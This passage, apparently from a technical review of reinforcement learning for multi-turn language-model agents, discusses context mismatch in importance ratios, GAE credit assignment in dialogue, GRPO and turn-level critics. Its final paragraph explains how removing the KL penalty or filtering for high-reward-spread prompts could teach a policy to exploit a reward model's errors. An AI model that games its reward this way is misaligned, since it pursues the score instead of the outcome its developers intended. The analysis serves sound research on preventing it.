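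Another fault can arise if the software trains on a different context from the one the agent was given. Many agents receive only the most recent turns, to save memory. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 based on the last two turns, but the training program uses the whole transcript and computes 0.3. If the program compares the two, the importance ratio is 0.5 before any update. If it also recalculates the old probability from the whole transcript, the ratio is 1 and the mismatch is invisible, much as with the software mismatch between generation and training programs. Unlike the other diagnoses, this one can be tested simply, by recomputing the probabilities with the exact text the agent was given and checking whether they agree.

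### Which findings should apply to open-ended dialogue

GAE works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so a dialogue policy with $\lambda = 0.95$ and one score at the end of the conversation will have the same trouble crediting its first reply. The critic's bias towards early tokens may be an even greater risk in dialogue, because RLHF recipes such as PPO-max start the critic from the reward model. Training the critic before the policy is a sensible precaution, which the Fudan team had already found useful for single replies.

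GRPO would probably also penalise good turns in bad open-ended conversations, but it is unknown whether this would cause the same accelerating collapse as in search agents. Search agents often start with nearly identical queries, while opening replies in open conversation may vary more.

Turn-level critics may help in dialogue, but there is little evidence that they do. MTPO, which learned from preferences between whole conversations, used one prediction per turn, but its developers did not test the effect of that choice separately. A user's next message is also harder to predict than the result of a click in an online shop, and *RAGEN*'s results on Frozen Lake suggest that unpredictability can cancel a critic's advantage.

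Some of the repairs could backfire with a learned reward. Yuan and colleagues removed the KL penalty because a rule-based check of a maths answer is hard to exploit, which is not true of a reward model for chat. *RAGEN*'s filter keeps the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. In a checkable task, those are the prompts that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With a reward model, they may also be the prompts on which the reward model's errors vary most. Training on them would then teach the policy to exploit those errors, and a more stable optimiser would only make it do so more reliably.
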